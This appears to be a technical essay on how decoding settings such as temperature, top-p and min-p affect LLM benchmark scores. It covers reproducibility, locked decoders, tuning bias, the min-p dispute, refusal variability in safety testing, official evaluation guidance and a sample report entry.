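The phrase "default settings" is ambiguous. In llama-server it means a temperature of 0.80 with three truncation rules, and in Anthropic's API it meant a temperature of 1. For a reasoning model it also includes an effort level, which the provider can change between versions. To repeat a test run with default settings, a reader would need the temperature, the effort level, the limit on output length and the version of the model or program.

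The number of runs matters most on small tests such as AIME, where chance alone can separate single runs by more than ten points. If a paper gives one score without stating how many runs it averages, a reader can't tell whether a five-point lead reflects a real difference.

### What a locked decoder hides

Harding and Sharadin count whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests as part of the model, so a locked decoder is part of the model. By this rule, the decoder became part of Claude Opus in April 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting customers change the settings. For GPT-6.1 Terra, whether the decoder is part of the model depends on whether the customer has reasoning turned on or off, although the weights presumably stay the same.

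This is an awkward way to define a model, but it describes the tests accurately. A Fable 5.2 score measures the weights, the decoder and the effort level together. The score is good evidence of what customers can get from the product, since they can't change the decoder either, but it is weaker evidence about the weights alone.

If Alibaba had sold Qwen-2.5-3B only as a product with locked sampling settings, a tester who made the same six sampled attempts at the plate problem would have seen only failures. The tester could have made more attempts or rephrased the question, but could not have learned that the model succeeds with greedy decoding.

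Testers also can't use most of the other procedures described earlier. Power sampling needs the probability of the whole text and has to restart the model from the middle of it. Branching on the first token requires prefilling, which means supplying the beginning of the model's answer. Fable 5.2 rejects requests that use prefilling, and Anthropic's Opus models stopped supporting it with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Checking a model's reasoning is also harder, because Anthropic returns summaries of its Fable models' thinking but never the raw chain of thought. Voting and pass@k still work, but only at the provider's setting.

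When a product locks the temperature, an outsider can still estimate how often a model would give each very short answer at another temperature. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and over many attempts at the locked temperature it gives A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. Squaring these shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, which is how often each answer would appear at half the temperature. A thousand attempts would estimate A's share at the locked temperature to within about 3 percentage points.

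This calculation doesn't work when the model thinks before answering. A lower temperature would affect how every token in the chain of thought is sampled, not only the final answer, and the frequencies of the final answers aren't enough to work out the effect. Fable 5.2 always has thinking on, so the calculation can't be used for it, even for one-word answers.

Repeated attempts are also expensive for outsiders. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, including thinking tokens, so an attempt that uses 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents. At that rate, the 1,024 attempts that Wu and colleagues made at each temperature would cost about $410 per question. The roughly 24,000 attempts that Orly and colleagues used for a full temperature profile would cost about $9,600, if the API allowed such a profile.

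The developer faces only one of these restrictions, the cost of computation. It has the weights, so it can read the scores for every token, run the model at any temperature, start an answer with any words and measure complete profiles. It can also test whether a failure in the product disappears under another decoder. Outsiders must rely on the developer for this information. The information matters beyond the product because anyone who stole the weights could also choose the decoder.

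## Whether to fix, optimize or report the settings

An evaluator who can choose the settings has four options: use one setting for every model, follow each provider's recommendation, find the best setting for each model, or report results across a range. The best choice depends on the purpose of the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the EU), says that evaluators should always score answers the same way for every model, but that how strictly they standardize the way models produce answers should depend on what they want to learn.

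### One setting for every model

If every model runs at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, the evaluator can't favor a model by picking its settings. The evaluator also doesn't have to search for the best settings. Fixed settings are clearly right for some comparisons. For example, someone testing whether a new prompt helps a particular model should keep the temperature the same for both prompts, or they won't know whether the prompt or the temperature made the difference.

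Fixing the temperature is harder to defend when comparing different models, because the same temperature doesn't have the same effect on each. In the extreme case of the earlier model with doubled output weights, an evaluator who ran it and the original at T = 1 would in effect be comparing one model at two temperatures. Real models differ in more complicated ways, but training doesn't put their scores on a common scale either. This is a concrete reason for Harding and Sharadin's view that identical conditions can hold one model back more than another.

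The harm is often small, since most of the larger models in the earlier experiments did about equally well at temperatures of 0 and 1. But it can be large for small reasoning models, which tend to loop under greedy decoding.

Many evaluators choose T = 0 as the common setting to reduce noise in the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues against this. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of similar questions. A score's error then comes from both the sampling of questions and the decoder's random draws while answering them. Greedy decoding removes the error from the draws but can increase the error from the questions.

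His example is a test of true/false questions that the model answers with a single token. At T = 1, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of these chances is 1/12, and the random draws in a single run add another 1/6 on average, for a total of 1/4. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. This removes the variance from the draws but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

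On a test of 100 such questions, the standard error is 5 points for a single run, whether greedy or sampled. Averaging more sampled runs reduces it to 4.1 points with two runs and 3.3 with six, and it approaches 2.9 with very many. Repeating the greedy run gives the same answers, so its error stays at 5.

In another of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1. The average success rate is 67% at T = 1 and 75% with greedy decoding, so lowering the temperature also raises the score by eight points. Miller calls this bias, which is fair if the evaluator wants to know how the model does at T = 1. Someone looking for the model's best performance might reasonably prefer the 75%. Miller objects only to lowering the temperature to reduce noise, not to studying a model at a low temperature for its own sake.

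Greedy decoding seems better suited to finding bugs than to measuring success rates. People usually defend it because it makes results easier to reproduce. This helps when checking an installation, because if answers that used to be identical start to differ, something in the software or hardware has probably changed. On a perfectly repeatable system, a greedy score also has no random error for the exact questions in a test. But most commercial services aren't perfectly repeatable, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small reasoning models scored markedly lower with the more repeatable settings. An average over ten sampled runs is also reproducible, in the sense that another laboratory should get a similar average.

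### The provider's setting

The provider's recommended setting is the natural choice for predicting how a model will behave in use. Most customers probably keep the defaults, and they have to when the settings are locked. The provider has usually seen far more of the model's output than an outside evaluator has. Using the recommended setting also prevents the evaluator from picking whichever setting happened to do well on the test.

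However, providers want good scores, and a provider may have chosen its recommended temperature by trying several on public benchmarks. The recommended setting would then already suit those benchmarks, and an outsider usually can't tell whether this happened.

People may also not use the recommended setting. Someone who downloads Qwen3-32B and runs it in llama-server without changing anything gets a temperature of 0.8, not the recommended 0.6. Suppose 80% of use is at the recommended setting, where a model solves 70% of some kind of problem, and 20% is at a program's default, where it solves 60%. The success rate in use is then 68%. Evaluators will seldom know these shares, but they can at least test the defaults of the most popular programs.

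Evaluators should also say whose use they have in mind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), distinguishes typical users from specialists and malicious users, and tests of a single attempt from tests in which people ask the same thing in hundreds of ways. Results at a developer's default settings are good evidence of what a typical user would get from a single attempt, but much weaker evidence about the other cases.

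Testing each model at its provider's default settings compares the models as products, which is what a customer choosing between two services needs. A researcher who wants to know which training method worked better needs a different comparison, because one provider may just have chosen better defaults.

### The best setting for each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping that model's settings the same across tasks. They consider this fairer because a setting shared by all models may suit some better than others. Harding and Sharadin recommend something similar.

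Some reported gains disappeared when published models were retested this way, with ten runs each on the small competitions. The three Open-RS models were made by further reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and their developers had reported strong improvements. In the retest, the Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, which was also trained from the DeepSeek model, kept a clear lead at 37.0%.

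The main danger is that the best score in a search is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 11 temperatures on a test of 30 questions, and that temperature makes no difference at all: the model has an even chance on every question at every temperature. The true success rate is 50%, and the standard deviation of a single run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or 9.1 percentage points. The largest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 11 runs will therefore score about 14 points too high, and the evaluator will report a success rate of about 64%. With ten runs per temperature, the standard deviation falls to 2.9 points and the excess to about 5.

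This is a worst case in one respect, because luck adds little to the apparent gain from tuning when one temperature really is much better than the others. But the differences between temperatures are often small, and then most of the gain can be luck.

The error also favors models that allow tuning. A locked model has only one temperature, so its score isn't inflated in this way. An evaluator who compared it with an equally good open model, tuned over 11 temperatures with one run each, would find the open model about 14 points ahead.

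Running the model again at the chosen temperature removes the error caused by lucky random draws. In the example, the new run would score 50% on average. A second error remains because different questions have different best temperatures, so the chosen temperature may suit these 30 questions better than others like them. To avoid both errors, the evaluator has to choose the temperature on one set of questions and measure the success rate on another.

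The International Network calls failing to keep tuning and scoring questions separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the search for a model's best performance. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for trying things out, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. On a competition like AIME, that would leave only six to nine questions for the score, so each would be worth at least 11 percentage points. The Network does say that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. For small tests, it makes more sense to tune on different material, such as an earlier year's competition.

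The questions an evaluator uses to tune the temperature don't have to match the test questions closely. Orly and colleagues found that the best shared temperature depends more on the number of attempts than on how hard the questions are, so a temperature tuned on somewhat easier questions should still work fairly well if the number of attempts is the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise keeping one setting across tasks, which also helps because the evaluator then makes one choice per model instead of one per test.

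### Equal tuning and the min-p dispute

A comparison of tuned methods is fair only if each method gets the same amount of tuning. Suppose two methods are equally good and chance moves each measured score by about one point. If an evaluator tries one method at five settings and the other at fifty, the second method's best score will be about 1.1 points higher on average, because it had more chances to get a lucky score. If some settings are better than others, the evaluator also had more chances to find a good one for the second method.

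This was part of a dispute over the truncation rule min-p. In 2024, *Turning Up the Heat* argued that min-p produces better and more varied text than other samplers. Its main tables show each method at the settings that gave the best overall results, a choice based mainly on published scores and common recommendations.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. They found that in one set of comparisons, judged by another language model, min-p had been tuned about twice as much as top-p and ten times as much as sampling with temperature alone. They also found that the original paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p.

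Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own comparison on the GSM8K word problems. They used nine models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, with 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, six values for each truncation rule and three random seeds. To give each sampler equal tuning, they drew the same number of its settings at random, varying that number from 1 to 100, and took the best score. They repeated this 150 times and averaged the results. Min-p did about as well as the other samplers. The min-p team pointed out that the prompt format was wrong for most of the models, so Schaeffer and colleagues ran everything again with the standard format. This time min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

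The number of settings is an imperfect measure of effort, because some settings are obviously worse than others. In the original study with human raters, one of the two top-p conditions used p = 0.1, which leaves very few tokens to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this value unfairly weakened top-p, and the min-p team used 0.9 and 0.95 when they repeated the study.

Min-p can still make high temperatures usable, as the earlier experiment with software bugs showed. This helps people who need a high temperature, but those who can choose a lower one gain little. The human ratings followed a similar pattern. In the repeated study, min-p did better than the other samplers only in conditions where its own ratings were lower than at lower temperatures.

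### A range of settings

Reporting several settings avoids picking one for every reader. If one model scores higher than another at every temperature, the comparison hardly depends on how the temperature is chosen. If the ranking changes with temperature, readers can use the results at the temperature that matters to them. Scores at several temperatures also show whether a model's good score depends on a setting that users might easily change.

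The most obvious objection to reporting a range of settings is that testing four temperatures takes four times as many runs as testing one. An evaluator can reduce the number by doing most runs at one main setting and only a few at the others. Another objection is that a range gives companies more numbers to choose from when they advertise. The evaluator can prevent some of this by naming the main setting before the test starts. The International Network regards such advance plans, called preregistration, as best practice.

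Averaging results over the whole temperature range into one score makes sense only with weights from outside the test, such as how often people use each setting. The range has no natural weighting of its own, as the earlier comparison of T with 1/T showed.

Results for individual questions are often more useful than another average. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, considers two agents with the same accuracy. One always fails the same tasks, so its users can learn to avoid them or fix the cause. The other fails different tasks each time, so nobody can predict which attempt will go wrong. The Princeton group runs each task five times to distinguish these cases. An agent will tend to look like the first at a low temperature and like the second at a higher one, so any report of such a finding should include the temperature.

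### Dangerous capabilities and refusals

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm needs the highest success rate over all the settings that person could reach. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts at the default temperature and in 15% at another temperature that users can select. The default result describes ordinary customers well, but it would greatly understate how often someone trying to complete the task could succeed. Averaging the two rates would also understate this, because that person can choose the more successful setting.

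The settings an evaluator has to consider depend on what users can change. For a locked product, they are limited to the provider's decoder, at every effort level and with as many attempts as a user could pay for, while for a model with public weights they include any decoder at all. Nobody can test them all, so the highest success rate an evaluator finds may be well below the highest possible. Picking the best of many results also inflates the measured rate, because some settings score well by luck. Fresh runs on separate tasks correct for the luck, but they can't reveal a better setting that nobody tried.

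For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models at the upper limit of their abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. That figure covers methods such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing among several answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decoding settings. AISI also considers how much skill, knowledge and computing power different malicious actors have. An elaborate search over decoders matters less if those actors couldn't carry it out.

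Refusals also vary with the settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, each at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of the requests.

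Across five responses at a single temperature, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at T = 0 and for 13% to 24% at T = 1. The judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model at T = 0, and two judge models agreed on only 89% of labels.

The share of requests with a change also depends on how many responses the evaluator collects. If a model departs from its usual decision 2% of the time, five responses will include a departure about 10% of the time and twenty responses about 33% of the time. So the 18% to 28% share would probably rise with more responses.

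For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the decision from many samples 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. This is good advice for finding a model's usual decision, but that may be the wrong thing to measure for serious misuse, where an occasional failure to refuse can be enough to cause harm. The evaluator then needs to estimate how often such failures happen, which takes many more samples.

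### Official and expert guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance on automated tests, called AI 800-2, in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. According to the Princeton comment, the draft gives four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (results carry over to real conditions), cost control and performance optimization.

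These principles favor different settings. Comparability is the usual argument for giving every model the same settings, while external validity favors the settings people use, and performance optimization favors the best settings for each model. Cost control limits how many settings an evaluator can try. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, which measure how much results change with test conditions, and notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior." NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary.

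The International Network built on the NIST draft and gives more specific guidance on decoding. It tells evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that outputs still vary at a temperature of zero. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and rejected. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a score is the only result or the best of many.

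METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, addresses incomplete searches differently. Its guidelines aim to estimate what a model could do with moderate elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator tries some basic elicitation, then judges which of the remaining failures more work could easily fix. A repetition loop at T = 0 would presumably count as easy to fix, since a higher temperature often stops it, but a wrong idea about the mathematics wouldn't. In METR's example protocol, evaluators do their elicitation on development tasks and then run separate test tasks a suitable number of times, which also guards against settings that did well only by chance.

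The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because the developers that sign it make commitments. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the relevant appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimize under-elicitation, and match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include changing the amount of computation, tools, prompts and further training, but not temperature. Still, a developer that tested at only one temperature would find it hard to claim minimal under-elicitation if a routine temperature change raised the success rate. One setting also can't match both misusers and ordinary customers if they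 use different settings.

### A sample report entry

A report can meet most of these demands in a few lines. This entry is for an imaginary open model, with made-up results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing open models on single attempts at competition mathematics |
| Model and software | Model M, 8 billion parameters, version 1.2; vLLM, with version number and hardware |
| Settings | T = 0.6, then top-p 0.95; no top-k or min-p; limit of 32,768 output tokens |
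| Who chose them, and how | The evaluator chose T from 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, using ten runs at each on 50 tuning questions. The developer recommends the top-p value. Every other model had the same search. |
| Runs | Ten on each of 200 other questions, with different seeds |
| Success rate | 62.0% (95% interval 56.7% to 67.3%) |
| Unfinished answers | 3% reached the output limit; counted as wrong |
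| Profile, pass@1 | 57.5% at T = 0.2, 62.0% at 0.6, 61.0% at 1.0, 38.0% at 1.4 |
| Profile, pass@10 | 68% at T = 0.2, 79% at 0.6, 84% at 1.0, 71% at 1.4 |

The interval treats the 200 questions as the sample. The evaluator averages the ten results for each question and takes the standard deviation of those averages, here 0.38. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 2.7 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give an interval of about 2 points either way. Miller points out that this is wrong because ten answers to the same question provide little information about other questions. NIST has since published a more elaborate statistical method, AI 800-3, which it illustrates with results from 22 models.

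After fixing the temperature at 0.6, the evaluator measured the profile on the 200 scored questions. Even if T = 1.0 had scored two points higher there, the evaluator should still have reported the success rate at 0.6, because switching would bring back the lucky-setting problem. Someone who can check many attempts will care more about the last row, where 1.0 is the best of the four temperatures.

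For a model with a locked temperature, such as Fable 5.2, the evaluator would list the effort level, output limit and date in the settings line, and note that Anthropic fixes the temperature. The evaluator would have to mark the temperature profile as unavailable, but could report success rates at each of the five effort levels instead.
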